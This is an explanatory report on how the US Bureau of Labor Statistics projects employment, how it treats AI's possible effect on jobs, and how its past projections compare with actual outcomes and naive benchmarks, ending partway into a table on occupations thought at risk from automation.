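# How far to trust US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections of AI's effect on jobs: stated caveats and accuracy record

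## How BLS makes its projections and what it says about AI uncertainty

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year projections of employment by industry and occupation and updates them every year. They underlie the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, one of the country's most widely used career guides. Students, parents, counselors and jobseekers use the projections to see which jobs will be in demand. State workforce agencies build their own projections from the national ones, and policymakers use both when deciding which education and training programs to fund.

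Each projection set covers a base year and a target year ten years later. The current set runs from 2025 to 2035, and BLS released it on August 27, 2026. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), total employment rises from 170.3 million jobs to 176.2 million, a gain of 3.5 percent, after growth of 10.9 percent in the previous decade. BLS breaks that total down into about 300 detailed industries and about 800 detailed occupations, and it sorts the occupations into 22 major groups such as "office and administrative support".

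On the concepts page of its handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) distinguishes its projections from forecasts. It describes a forecast as an attempt to predict actual outcomes, and a projection as a plausible scenario that follows from stated assumptions. A student choosing a degree will probably treat the number as a forecast anyway, but a careful reader can examine the assumptions and where each one enters the calculation.

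### From people to jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' basic method has hardly changed since the late 1970s. The *Employment Projections* chapter of the agency's Handbook of Methods describes six steps, the first of which is to project the labor force. Analysts start with the Census Bureau's population projections for groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. For each group, they extend the past trend in the participation rate, the share of the group that works or looks for work. (They extend it in log-odds, which keeps the rate between 0 and 100 percent.) They then multiply each group's projected rate by its projected population and add the results to get the labor force in the target year.

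That labor force goes into the US Macro Model, a model of the whole economy that BLS licenses from S&P Global Market Intelligence. The model is designed to reach full employment in the target year. BLS also supplies other inputs, including inflation and the growth of labor productivity (output per hour of work), and the model calculates gross domestic product (GDP) and total employment. According to BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview*, the labor force is the most important of these inputs.

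Next, analysts divide GDP among the goods and services that households, businesses, governments and foreigners buy. A car sold to a household needs steel, and the steel needs inputs of its own, so BLS traces purchases back through the suppliers with an input-output model:

g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here e lists final purchases by commodity, B gives the inputs each industry uses per dollar of its output, D gives each industry's share in making each commodity, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse accounts for the whole chain of suppliers, and g is each industry's resulting output.

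BLS then uses past data to estimate how each industry's total hours of work depend on its output, on wages relative to the price of that output, and on a trend that stands in for technological change. It divides projected hours by hours per job to get the number of jobs. The industry figures have to agree with total employment from the macro model, and analysts repeat the steps until the results are consistent.

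The last step turns industries into occupations. Every industry has a staffing pattern, the share of its jobs held by each occupation, and the arithmetic is simple:

jobs in an occupation = sum over all industries of (industry employment × the occupation's share of that industry's jobs)

BLS projects self-employed workers separately and adds them in.

Suppose an industry grows from 1,000 jobs to 1,050 while clerks fall from 10 to 8 percent of its staff. The number of clerks then falls from 100 to 84. If the staffing pattern had not changed, the industry's growth would have added 5 clerks, for a total of 105, so the change in the pattern results in 21 fewer clerks. Because the shares must sum to 100 percent, the rest of the staff rises from 90 to 92 percent, or from 900 jobs to 966.

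BLS economists use much of their judgment in setting those shares. They start from a survey of employers, then adjust the shares after studying past data, reading articles and interviewing experts. They look for five kinds of change: what an industry produces, who employs the people doing a task, how productive workers in an occupation are, which occupation a task belongs to, and whether a person or a machine does it.

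AI can therefore enter the calculation in two places, as BLS explains in its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*. It can lower the number of workers an industry needs for a given output, or change the mix of workers within it. (Since November 2026 that page has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI" for AI. The new term does not reflect a change in method. A September order made it the government's preferred term, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.) But both numbers in the formula reflect every influence at once, from ageing to online shopping. BLS warns that nobody can use the projections to isolate the effect of one technology, so they contain no figure for jobs lost or gained to AI as a whole.

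### Why mass unemployment cannot appear

In August 2026, BLS restated its main assumptions in the technical note to its *Employment Projections* release. It assumes full employment in the target year, meaning that nearly everyone in the labor force who wants work has it, apart from people between jobs. BLS does not try to anticipate business cycles. It also assumes that labor productivity and technology will advance in line with historical experience. In its handbook, BLS also assumes that there will be no major new wars, natural disasters or pandemics, and that important existing laws will stay in place.

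Assuming full employment is reasonable because nobody can say whether 2035 will be a boom year or a recession year, and people planning a career care more about lasting shifts between kinds of work. It also makes one set of projections comparable with the next, since every target year is at the same point in the business cycle. But it means the projections can't show whether AI will raise overall unemployment, which is one of the questions people most want answered.

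For 2024–34, "in line with history" meant that BLS projected output per hour in private nonfarm business to grow by 1.7 percent a year, the same rate as from 2014 to 2024 and close to the 1.6 percent of 2004 to 2014. BLS also projected unemployment of 4.1 percent in 2034, compared with 4.0 percent in 2024. It published these inputs in its table *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025).

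If AI doubled that productivity growth to 3.4 percent a year in every industry, output per hour would end the decade about 40 percent higher instead of 19 percent, but projected employment would not change. BLS says in the technical note that if the extra growth is uniform across industries, "output is higher, productivity is higher, and employment is the same". Because full employment fixes the number of workers, all of the gain appears as more output.

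For total employment, this follows directly from the assumption. For each industry, it also requires buyers to want proportionally more of everything. BLS's model of consumer spending relates purchases of each product to income, among other things, and richer households would presumably not buy 18 percent more of every item. So even a uniform gain would probably shift some jobs between industries.

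Productivity gains that differ by industry matter more, and a two-industry example shows how the method would treat them. Suppose a labor force of 100,000 is split evenly between insurance and home care, ignoring the few people between jobs. AI then lets insurers meet demand with 40,000 workers. The method would project 60,000 jobs in home care, because the labor force and the full-employment assumption have already fixed total employment at 100,000.

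In a real economy, home care might hire only 3,000 of the 10,000 displaced workers, and unemployment would reach 7 percent. The BLS framework can't produce that result, whatever industry productivity figures analysts choose. It also wouldn't show displaced workers giving up looking for work unless analysts changed the labor force trends by hand, because it bases the size of the labor force on population and past participation trends. The method can therefore show AI moving people between industries or occupations, but not leaving large numbers of them without work.

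BLS accepts that productivity gains could be uneven and that its methods could handle this, but according to the technical note, it "has no data on which to base these differential productivity impacts". It therefore relies on historical patterns and calls the alternative "highly speculative". As a result, its projections also leave out much of the movement between industries, except where analysts have found specific reasons to adjust.

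People misread the totals. Josh Bersin's *US Workforce In 2035* (2026), a consultant's commentary on the new projections, treats them as proof that talk of AI job losses was wrong and that labor shortages are likely. The totals support neither conclusion. Total employment rises because BLS projects a larger labor force and assumes that it finds work. BLS says that it does not project shortages or surpluses, and that it is a mistake to subtract one total from the other, because employment counts jobs while the labor force counts people, some of whom hold two jobs.

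### If technology moves faster than it used to

The historical-pace assumption is weaker than the full-employment assumption in one respect, because events can contradict it before the projection period ends. BLS wrote in the 2026 technical note that if technology advances much more rapidly than it has in the past, historical relationships would probably break down and its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It added in the next paragraph that recent developments in AI have raised the prospect of such an acceleration. BLS also describes the methods in its handbook as "not designed for extremely rapid structural change".

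This caveat is stronger than the usual reminder that the future is uncertain, which would mean only that the true figure lies somewhere around the projected one. BLS is describing a condition under which the projected figure would stop being a useful guide at all, and it gives no probability for that condition. By BLS's own account, a reader who thinks rapid AI progress is likely should discount the projections heavily.

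BLS has reasons for thinking the condition will not arise. An occupation consists of many tasks, so a tool that does some of them may change the work without reducing the number of workers. Employers also need time to work out how to use a new technology, even one that is improving fast. BLS economists Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) add in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* that regulation, cost and development problems can slow adoption, and that displacement has tended to take longer than technologists expect. They give the example of the smartphone, which spread through workplaces and probably changed many tasks but seems to have displaced few workers. BLS also cites research by the sociologist Michael Handel on occupations that observers had considered at risk from automation.

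In its AI factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS says the historical-pace assumption "has generally proven strong". That record comes from earlier technologies, and it applies to AI to the extent that adoption was slow because organizations were slow to change, which AI does not obviously fix. The record is less relevant if adoption was slow because each new tool was narrow, since a general-purpose system can take on many tasks in an occupation at once. BLS does not try to separate these two explanations.

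### The convincing-evidence rule

BLS researches new technologies, such as AI, whose effects do not yet show in past data, and adjusts its projections "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change". For an established technology, staff ask whether a visible effect will grow, continue or fade. For an emerging one, Machovec and colleagues write, they ask whether the evidence supports a conclusion about both the direction and the size of the effect. Using that test, BLS adjusted for digital cameras in the 2000s, projecting a fall in employment of photographic process workers, but made no adjustment for self-driving trucks in the 2010s.

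The Bureau of Labor Statistics staff poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* describes the procedure for generative AI. Staff used published AI exposure scores, which measure how far AI could do or assist an occupation's tasks, to choose the occupations most worth studying. They then looked for productivity gains, replacement of workers by software, and extra demand that AI itself might create. They changed the table of industries and occupations only after this research, so a high exposure score did not automatically affect an occupation's projected employment.

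For the 2025–35 projections, BLS staff considered large language models, image and video generation, and AI agents, according to the factsheet. BLS made most of the resulting changes in computer and mathematical occupations; arts and media; business, sales and office work; and the legal services industry. Some changes were new, while others repeated or revised changes from earlier projections.

If an analyst sees a 30 percent chance that AI will remove 40 percent of an occupation's jobs and a 70 percent chance that it will have no effect, the expected loss is 12 percent. Under a convincing-evidence rule, the adjustment might well be zero because the evidence does not establish the loss. A projection made this way is closer to the best-documented outcome than to an average over all possible outcomes. In principle, the rule should hold back speculative gains as well as speculative losses, so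 it need not make the outlook too optimistic. But a small projected effect may reflect thin evidence, and a reader cannot tell from the table whether BLS found a small effect or could not establish a large one.

The projections also lag behind developments in AI. Machovec and colleagues state that the AI judgments in the 2023–33 set rested on information available in June 2024. BLS accounts for newer information by publishing a new set each year, which helps someone choosing a course next autumn more than someone who chose one two years ago.

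### Exact figures, no error ranges

BLS publishes its projections to the nearest hundred jobs. In the 2025–35 release, for instance, it projects that utilities will gain 58,800 jobs. It gives no error ranges, so readers cannot tell whether BLS would consider a gain half or twice as large surprising. It also gives no figures for the years between 2025 and 2035, so the projections would not show a disruption that began in 2028 and had passed by 2035.

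In a box headed "Interpreting the Employment Projections", BLS concedes that the precision of the data does not account for the uncertainty of long-term change, and suggests that readers focus on "the direction and relative size of projected changes". By this advice, a reader can take from the table that one occupation will probably grow much faster than another, but should not plan around the exact number of jobs. BLS gives much the same answer to "How accurate are BLS projections?" on its questions page, and links to its evaluations of past projections. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that the direction and ranking of changes will be right even when the exact values are wrong, which might not be true under an uneven AI shock.

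Most of these warnings are recent. The *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2023), issued nine months after ChatGPT launched, does not mention AI. BLS already assumed full employment and gradual technological change in that year's technical note, but it added the explicit AI warnings only in its *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2024) and extended them slightly in its *Employment Projections* (2025).

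| Release | Projection set | Projected new jobs | What BLS said about technology and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 2022–32 | 4.7 million | Technology affects the labor market "gradually, not suddenly"; no mention of AI and no "Interpreting" box |
| August 2024 | 2023–33 | 6.7 million | First AI paragraphs: possible acceleration, methods unlikely to work if it is large, uniform gains leave employment unchanged, no data on uneven gains, conservative adjustment; first "Interpreting" box |
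| August 2025 | 2024–34 | 5.2 million | Conservative-adjustment rule added to the box; pointer to the case studies by Machovec and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2025–35 | 5.9 million | AI paragraphs almost unchanged; new categories ranking occupations by AI exposure |

For three releases, BLS has used the same words to say that it has no data on uneven productivity gains. In that time the agency has learned enough to adjust more occupations individually, but it has not changed its account of what it can measure across industries. Its full article on the 2025–35 projections may say more about the individual adjustments, but BLS's *Projections Overviews* (2026) page still listed that article as forthcoming at the start of December 2026.

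## BLS's evaluations of its past projections

Once a target year has passed, BLS can compare its projections with what happened. BLS's *Projections Evaluations Homepage* says it does this to help users understand the limits of the methods and to let staff review their own assumptions. The newest evaluation, from April 2026, covers the 2014–24 projections.

### How BLS scores itself

BLS's simplest measure is how often it correctly projected growth or decline, either for detailed occupations or for the 22 major groups. The size of the change doesn't matter, so a projection of 1 percent growth counts as correct even if the occupation grows by 40 percent.

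Share error is more demanding. For each occupation, BLS takes the gap between the projected and actual share of total employment, ignores the sign, and adds up the gaps:

share error = sum over all occupations of |projected share − actual share|

Suppose BLS projected that 60 of every 100 jobs would be in nursing and 40 in clerical work, but the actual split was 50–50. The two gaps add up to a share error of 20 percentage points, although moving 10 jobs would correct the projection. The share error counts each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation with too many jobs and once in the one with too few, so half of it is the percentage of jobs in the wrong occupation. BLS economists also use this halved figure, which they call a dissimilarity index.

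Neither score means much without a benchmark, and every other set of US occupational projections derives in some way from BLS's own. BLS therefore compares its projections with those of naïve models, an approach it adopted after *Evaluating BLS Projections* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005), a paper by two outside economists, recommended it. For occupations, the naïve model keeps each occupation's share of total employment unchanged for ten years, according to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*. Because this model assumes no change in the job mix, its share error also measures how much the mix actually changed.

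The table gives the last five sets of results from BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, from 2004–14 to 2014–24. The final column shows how far BLS's share error was below the naïve model's.

| Projection set | Direction right | Average growth, projected | Average growth, actual | Share error, BLS | Share error, naïve | BLS's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–14 | 82% of occupations | 13.0% | 3.4% | 13.6 | 15.6 | 13% |
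| 2006–16 | 78% of occupations | 10.4% | 3.6% | 14.5 | 15.8 | 8% |
| 2008–18 | 78% of occupations | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 7% |
| 2012–22 | 77% of groups | 10.8% | 13.2% | 17.1 | 17.8 | 4% |
| 2014–24 | 86% of groups | 6.5% | 12.9% | 19.6 | 21.1 | 7% |

Neighboring periods share most of their years, so these five tests are not independent. The direction scores for groups are not comparable with those for occupations, because a group can grow while many occupations in it shrink.

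### A small gain over "nothing changes"

Halving the 2014–24 share errors gives 9.8 percent of jobs in the wrong occupation for BLS and about 10.6 percent for the naïve model, which assumes nothing changes. In an economy of 170 million jobs, that is roughly 17 million misplaced jobs against 18 million. BLS's macro model, input-output tables and expert interviews together improved on the naïve model by less than one percentage point. In 2012–22, the gain was about a third of a percentage point.

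BLS's stated standard is that its model should beat the naïve model on most variables, and it does. In 2014–24, BLS came closer for 475 detailed occupations. The naïve model, which assumes that each occupation's share of jobs stays the same, came closer for 345, or about two in five.

Across the major occupational groups, BLS's share error for 2014–24 was 9.6, against 11.5 for the naïve model. Office and administrative support, production, and healthcare practitioners account for almost nine-tenths of the difference. Computers and machinery had been changing office and production work for decades, so BLS's method picks up some established technological trends.

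BLS seems to foresee only part of these shifts. Office and administrative support's share of employment moved by 2.07 percentage points, and BLS's projection was off by 1.44 points. If the error came from projecting too small a shift, BLS foresaw about 30 percent of it. The same calculation gives 27 percent for computer and mathematical occupations and 8 percent for sales, but 65 percent for production.

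BLS's direction scores look better than its share errors, but predicting growth for every occupation would also score well, because most occupations grow in most decades. In 2014–24, 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so that prediction would have been right for 18 groups (82 percent). BLS was right for 19 (86 percent).

Even that lead is uncertain, because 86 percent is 19 of 22 groups, which is inconsistent with BLS's own counts. BLS projected declines for two groups, and four declined. If both projected declines came true, BLS was right about 20 groups and beat the rule by two. If only one did, BLS was right about 18 and tied with the rule. If neither did, it was right about 16 and lost to the rule. BLS does not explain the discrepancy.

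An earlier BLS evaluation, Wyatt's (2010) *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, tested the same rule on detailed occupations, using a constant-share model in which every occupation grew by 14 percent. The model got the direction of change right for 67.7 percent of occupations, compared with 66.2 percent for BLS. BLS did better on the dissimilarity index, with 7.6 percent against the model's 8.1 percent, an improvement of about the same size as in the later sets.

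BLS advises readers to rely on the direction and relative size of projected changes, so its record on relative growth matters. BLS reports that it correctly identified faster-than-average growth for 58 percent of occupations in 2004–14, 57 percent in 2006–16, and 52 percent in 2008–18. For 2012–22 it reported 67 percent, but that figure is for major groups of occupations. It gave no figure for 2014–24.

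No whole number of groups out of 22 gives 67 percent, so BLS probably counts only the groups it expected to outpace the economy, or only those that did. That means a coin toss isn't quite the right comparison. Still, 52 percent is weak support for using the projections to choose between two careers.

### Errors in total growth and errors in the job mix

BLS projected too much growth in the three sets of projections ending in 2014, 2016 and 2018, and too little in the two sets since. It attributes the first two errors to the 2007–09 recession. For 2008–18, it notes that it made the projections during that recession and that the recovery took unusually long. For 2012–22, the labor force grew faster and unemployment ended up lower than BLS had projected.

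BLS projected that employment would grow 6.5 percent from 2014 to 2024, but it grew 12.9 percent. BLS attributes the gap to recovery and expansion after the recession and the pandemic. This can't be the whole explanation, because the projection assumed full employment in 2024 and therefore already included a full recovery. Labor force growth faster than BLS projected, or unemployment below the level it assumed, would have to account for much of the rest.

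The error in the total also distorts some of the published comparisons. BLS reports that 14 of the 22 groups had "above average" growth in 2014–24, but it defined that as growth of more than 8.5 percent, based on its projected average of 6.5 percent. The actual average was 12.9 percent, so some of those groups may have grown more slowly than average.

Errors in total growth are a poor measure of how well BLS foresees technology, because its method does not let technology change total employment much. Technology's effects appear in the job mix, which share error measures separately from the total. The business cycle also changes the mix, since a housing crash removes construction jobs and a pandemic removes restaurant jobs. But BLS cannot attribute all of its share error to recession and recovery. Share error grew from 13.6 in 2004–14 to 19.6 in 2014–24. The naïve model's error also grew,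 from 15.6 to 21.1, so the measured job mix was changing more. Changes in which occupations BLS could compare may account for part of the increase.

### Industries and an easy opponent

BLS evaluates its industry projections for 16 major sectors instead of the roughly 300 detailed industries, because classifications change too often at the finer level. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that BLS projected the right direction for 11 of the 16 sectors (69 percent). BLS expected manufacturing, utilities, information and the federal government to shrink, but all four grew. It expected mining to grow slightly, but mining shrank. Because four of the five errors were projected declines that didn't happen, guessing growth for every sector would probably have scored higher here as well.

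Earlier scores show no trend. BLS's *Industry Projections* summary lists scores of 67, 75, 63 and 81 percent for the four sets of projections from 2002–12 to 2008–18, and BLS reported 75 percent for 2012–22.

One of the largest misses was in transportation and warehousing, where BLS projected 4.8 million jobs for 2024 and the actual figure was 6.7 million, an error of 28.2 percent. The 2012–22 error was 29 percent. BLS doesn't give a reason, but the growth of online shopping is an obvious possibility. If so, technology added jobs that BLS had not foreseen. Because occupational projections start from industry projections, the error also affected the projections for drivers and warehouse workers. In both periods, the naïve model was more accurate than BLS for transportation and material moving occupations.

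BLS's 2014–24 projection of total wage and salary employment outside agriculture had an error of 6.0 percent, against 13.0 percent for the naïve model. The naïve model was a weak benchmark for this set, however, because for industries it extends a straight line fitted to the previous ten years of employment, which included the Great Recession. It projected 137.9 million jobs outside agriculture in 2024, fewer than the 139.7 million that already existed in 2014, according to BLS's evaluation of an earlier set. In construction, it projected 3.5 million jobs, and the actual number was 8.2 million.

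For 2008–18, BLS fitted the naïve model's trend line mostly to years before the recession, and that model came closer than BLS on total employment, with an error of 1 percent against 2 percent. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* for that period shows that BLS was more accurate in 11 of the 16 sectors. The industry projections are informative about which sectors will grow faster than others, but BLS's lead over the naïve model on total employment for 2014–24 mostly reflects that model's bad trend line.

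### What the older evaluations found

In the 1990s and early 2000s, BLS economists published breakdowns of what caused the errors in occupational projections, which the recent evaluations lack. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997) covers the 1984–95 projections, and Veneri evaluated the occupational ones. She isolated the errors from staffing patterns by recalculating the projections with actual industry employment, and the errors from industry employment by recalculating them with actual staffing patterns. Both sources mattered, but staffing patterns caused the larger errors, as they had in earlier evaluations.

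Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, repeated the exercise and reached the same conclusion. Their results also show that a projection can be accurate because errors in its inputs happen to cancel out. For example, BLS correctly projected 290,000 file clerks for 2000, but the projection would have been off by 12 percent with correct industry figures alone and by 11 percent with correct staffing patterns alone.

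This finding matters for AI because BLS analysts enter most of their judgments about technology in the staffing patterns. Both evaluations also found those judgments too conservative. *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment* (Rosenthal 1992) had found much the same in an earlier set of projections, where BLS projected average growth for too many occupations and underestimated most of the fast-growing ones.

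"Conservative" here means that projected changes were too small, whether BLS underestimated automation or overestimated it. In its 1984–95 projections, BLS correctly expected employers to use fewer typists but underestimated how many fewer. It also expected computerized office equipment to hold growth in administrative support jobs to 10.5 percent, but they grew by 20.5 percent. For 1988–2000, BLS projected growth of 1.1 percent for operators, fabricators and laborers. The actual figure was 13.6 percent, and Alpert and Auyer attribute the gap mainly to an overestimate of automation.

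Rosenthal, by then head of the projections office, compared sets of projections going back to 1960 in *The quality of BLS projections* (1999). He concluded that accuracy had not improved, despite experience and better data.

| Projection set | Occupations evaluated | Direction right | Average error in employment | Wrong directions that were missed declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 76 | 84% | 20.8% | 11 of 12 |
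| 1970–80 | 64 | 78% | 22.4% | 12 of 14 |
| 1980–90 | 132 | 81% | 21.1% | 24 of 25 |
| 1984–95 | 348 | 72% | 24.0% | 80 of 96 |

The last column is the most relevant to AI. When BLS got the direction wrong, it had nearly always projected growth for an occupation that then shrank. BLS had projected declines for only 37 of the 117 evaluated occupations that lost jobs in 1984–95. Rosenthal wrote of "a reluctance to project employment declines". Some of these misses were small, and changes in occupational definitions probably created others, but such a one-sided pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

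The 1984–95 projections were also more accurate for large occupations. The average error was 12 percent for occupations with at least 500,000 workers and 29 percent for those with fewer than 100,000. A reader can reasonably trust the projection for registered nurses more than the one for a small technical specialty.

BLS changed its procedures in response, and its analysts projected declines for 125 occupations in the 1996–2006 set. Rosenthal left open whether this would help. Wyatt's evaluation eleven years later gives little sign that it did, since BLS predicted the direction of change less accurately than the constant-share model. However, the evaluation covers only about half of the occupations, and a change in definitions makes its results less reliable. The official count of managers fell from 8.3 million in 1998 to 5.9 million in 2006, and Wyatt thought a stricter definition was the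 most likely cause. Employment of financial managers, which BLS had projected to grow 18 percent, appears to have fallen 37 percent.

### What BLS has not graded

BLS never evaluated its 2010–20 projections, because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data. For 2014–24, it did not evaluate the labor force or macroeconomic projections. The labor force omission matters because BLS had overestimated labor force growth in all three sets from 2004–14 to 2008–18. BLS's *Labor Force Projections* summary lists projected growth of 10, 8 and 8 percent and actual growth of 6, 5 and 5 percent. Without a labor force evaluation for 2014–24, readers cannot tell how much of that decade's unexpected job growth came from a larger labor force.

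BLS (2015) evaluated the projection sets ending in 2006, 2008 and 2010 together, but left out occupations because their classification had changed. Wyatt had already evaluated the occupational projections for the set ending in 2006. That left the occupational projections for 1998–2008 and 2000–10 unevaluated, although technology may have mattered most in those years, when the internet spread through workplaces.

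For 2012–22, BLS compared only occupations whose codes matched one-to-one between the two years. The government revises those codes partly to capture new and emerging occupations, so the comparison probably left out some of the work that had changed most. For 2014–24, BLS mapped the old codes to the new ones, which let it include every occupation but required estimates wherever an occupation had split. The share errors for the two periods cover different sets of jobs, so the rise from 17.1 to 19.6 does not reliably show that accuracy worsened.

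BLS has not yet evaluated any projections that it adjusted for generative AI. Its 2023–33 projections include such adjustments, and if BLS keeps to its recent pace, it will publish its evaluation of them in about 2035.

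## Independent tests and occupations changed by technology

BLS never evaluated its occupational projections for 2000–10 or 2010–20, but Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested both sets in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020). He compared projected and actual growth in the workforce shares of about 100 groups of occupations, so errors in total employment don't affect the result. He ended the second test in 2019, before the pandemic.

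His measure is R², the fraction of the variation in occupations' actual growth rates that the projections account for. At 100 percent, a straight-line formula would turn every projection into the correct growth rate, and at zero the projections would be no help. The projections accounted for 16.3 percent of the variation for 2000–10 and 25.6 percent for 2010–19. The fit is weaker still for narrower occupations, the ones most people look up when they choose a career.

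Atalay also tested the automation scores of Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. With advice from machine-learning experts, Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They identified job characteristics, such as persuasion and caring for others, that separated the two groups, and used them to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The scores alone explained 18.5 percent of the variation in 2010–19, nearly three-quarters as much as BLS's whole procedure.

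Together, the scores and the BLS projections explained 33.9 percent of the variation, 8.3 points more than the projections alone. The projections had captured more than half of what the scores could explain but missed some useful information about technology. Suppose BLS projects the same growth for two occupations, and Frey and Osborne give one a 10 percent chance of automation and the other 90 percent. By Atalay's estimates, the second occupation's share of employment would grow about 14 percentage points less over ten years.

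BLS could not have used these exact scores, because Frey and Osborne first published them in 2013. But the scores were built from the Labor Department's own database of job characteristics. Atalay also estimated how much weight to give the scores using data from the same decade he tested them on, which probably makes them look slightly better than they are.

The scores correlate at 0.79 with a standard measure of how routine an occupation is, so they may have worked mainly by picking out the clerical and factory jobs that computers had been eroding for decades. If so, it is more surprising that BLS missed the information, and the result is a weaker guide to the effects of AI that can do non-routine work.

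### A test from the early years of the microcomputer

Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, examined projections that BLS published in 1981, just before personal computers spread through offices. BLS expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to provide 28 percent of employment growth from 1978 to 1990, but they had provided 52 percent by 1989. It expected machine operators, laborers, farm laborers and service workers to provide 34 percent, but they provided only 9 percent.

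Bishop and Carter then tried a much simpler method, extending the 1972 to 1980 trend in each major group's share of employment to 1989. The average error was 6.5 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for BLS. The comparison is a bit unfair to BLS because the extrapolation started two years later and had less change to predict.

A fairer comparison measures each method against the assumption that shares stayed constant from that method's own starting year. On that basis, BLS reduced the average error by 37 percent and the extrapolation by 52 percent. When Bishop and Carter also adjusted the trends for the business cycle, which they thought sounder in principle, the reduction was 38 percent, almost the same as BLS's. The case for simple trends is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures. BLS's underestimate of skilled work is well established regardless.

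They blamed BLS's method of holding most industries' staffing patterns constant unless its analysts had a reason to change them. BLS did this because it lacked comparable survey data from different years. Analysts thought of projecting a big change as "going out on a limb". In earlier projections, BLS had extended past trends in staffing patterns, an approach that outperformed the constant-share assumption by 59 percent for 1966–75 and by 45 percent for 1970–80.

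But past trends barely reflect the effects of a technology that is only starting to spread, which matters for AI. Businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, so past employment data contained almost no trace of them. Neither the BLS projections nor the simple extrapolation accounted for how much microcomputers would slow the growth of clerical jobs.

BLS published the paper in its own journal, the *Monthly Labor Review*, with an editor's note that did not dispute the findings. The editor warned that a change in occupational classification would make the 1990 projections extremely difficult to evaluate, and promised an official evaluation for 1992. Rosenthal's evaluation that year reached a similar conclusion.

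### Film, trucks and telephones

BLS presents photographic process workers as a case where it adjusted its projections for a new technology in time. Digital cameras were already replacing film when BLS projected that employment in the occupation would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. Machovec and colleagues point out that the historical data did not yet show a decline, so extrapolating the trend would have missed it.

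Employment fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, and by 2023 it was down to 9,200. BLS had the direction right but foresaw only about a third of the loss. The direction was probably enough for a student deciding whether to enter the trade, and BLS advises people to use the projections that way. The size mattered more to someone already working in a photo lab, because retirements and ordinary job changes might absorb a 24 percent decline over ten years, but probably not one of 67 percent.

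Self-driving trucks were much less certain. Google's cofounder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that autonomous cars would be widely available within five years, and Frey and Osborne's scores put transportation among the fields at high risk. BLS expected regulation and public safety concerns to delay any effect, so it did not adjust its projection. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. BLS was right not to project a fall in that period, though driverless trucks could still affect employment later.

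BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 percent from 2010 to 2020, but Atalay reports that it fell by almost half. A 2022 study by the sociologist Michael Handel, published by BLS, shows that employment had already fallen 37 percent between 1999 and 2009, so BLS was projecting that a steep and visible decline would reverse.

According to Handel, BLS researchers attributed most of the decline to "do not call" registries and caller ID, so automation was apparently not the main cause. An analyst who asked only whether a machine could make sales calls would have missed the registries and caller ID. Even so, extending the trend would have given a much better projection than BLS's.

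### How much change the projections miss

Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, argues that BLS often gets the direction of change right but understates the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. Atalay's results support a similar figure, since his regressions imply that occupations' actual growth rates were spread 2.1 times as widely as the projected rates in 2010–19 and 2.3 times as widely in 2000–10.

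In Atalay's estimates, each extra percentage point of growth that BLS projected for an occupation went with about 1.1 points of extra actual growth in 2010–19 and 0.9 in 2000–10. The differences BLS projected were therefore about the right size on average, and doubling its projected changes would be a mistake. Most of the missing change was movement, both up and down, that BLS did not foresee at all. Anyone who starts with the occupations that changed most will therefore find that BLS projected too little change, even if its projections are unbiased on average.

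Heppner's most striking example is data scientists, whose employment he says grew by 553 percent when BLS had projected 23 percent. Much of that growth probably comes from a change in classification. Handel's tables show 2,300 jobs in a leftover category of mathematical occupations in 2018, and 33,200 in "data scientists and math occupations, all other" in 2019, under a new classification. A conversion table from WisConomy (2021), Wisconsin's labor market information service, links the new category to mathematical technicians and other mathematical scientists.

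Hiring can't explain a fourteenfold increase in one year, so many of these workers must previously have been counted under other job titles. Any ten-year projection that had ended when Heppner wrote would have started before the new category existed, so his growth figure almost certainly includes the effect of this reclassification. But BLS did underestimate growth in this kind of work. According to Handel's figures, mathematical and statistical occupations as a whole grew 59 percent from 2008 to 2018, against a projected 20 percent.

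Heppner's other examples involve far more workers. BLS expected retail sales employment to hold steady, but it began to fall after 2014. BLS also expected the long decline in secretarial and administrative jobs to level off.

Heppner proposes that BLS use charts of past employment more, require a rigorous justification for any departure from an established trend, publish ranges of uncertainty, and concentrate on the largest occupations. The rule about trends would probably have prevented the telemarketer error, but if applied too strictly, it would also have blocked the correct adjustment for digital cameras. Publishing ranges would not block such adjustments, and BLS could base the ranges on its own past errors.

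### Occupations that experts thought were at risk

BLS and its critics picked photographic workers, truck drivers, telemarketers and data scientists to make a point, so these occupations can't be used to estimate BLS's error rate. Handel chose his cases better, collecting 27 occupations that widely cited books and papers on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk from robots and AI. Together they held about 31 million jobs in 2008, a fifth of the total. He then compared BLS's projections for 2008–18 with what happened.

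BLS projected that employment in these occupations would grow by 7.8 percent, and it grew by 7.5 percent. Handel concluded that the record gives no reason to think BLS systematically underestimates job losses. He worked at BLS, so his study is not an independent test. But the projections for individual occupations had large errors even though the total was close, as this selection from his tables shows.

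| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
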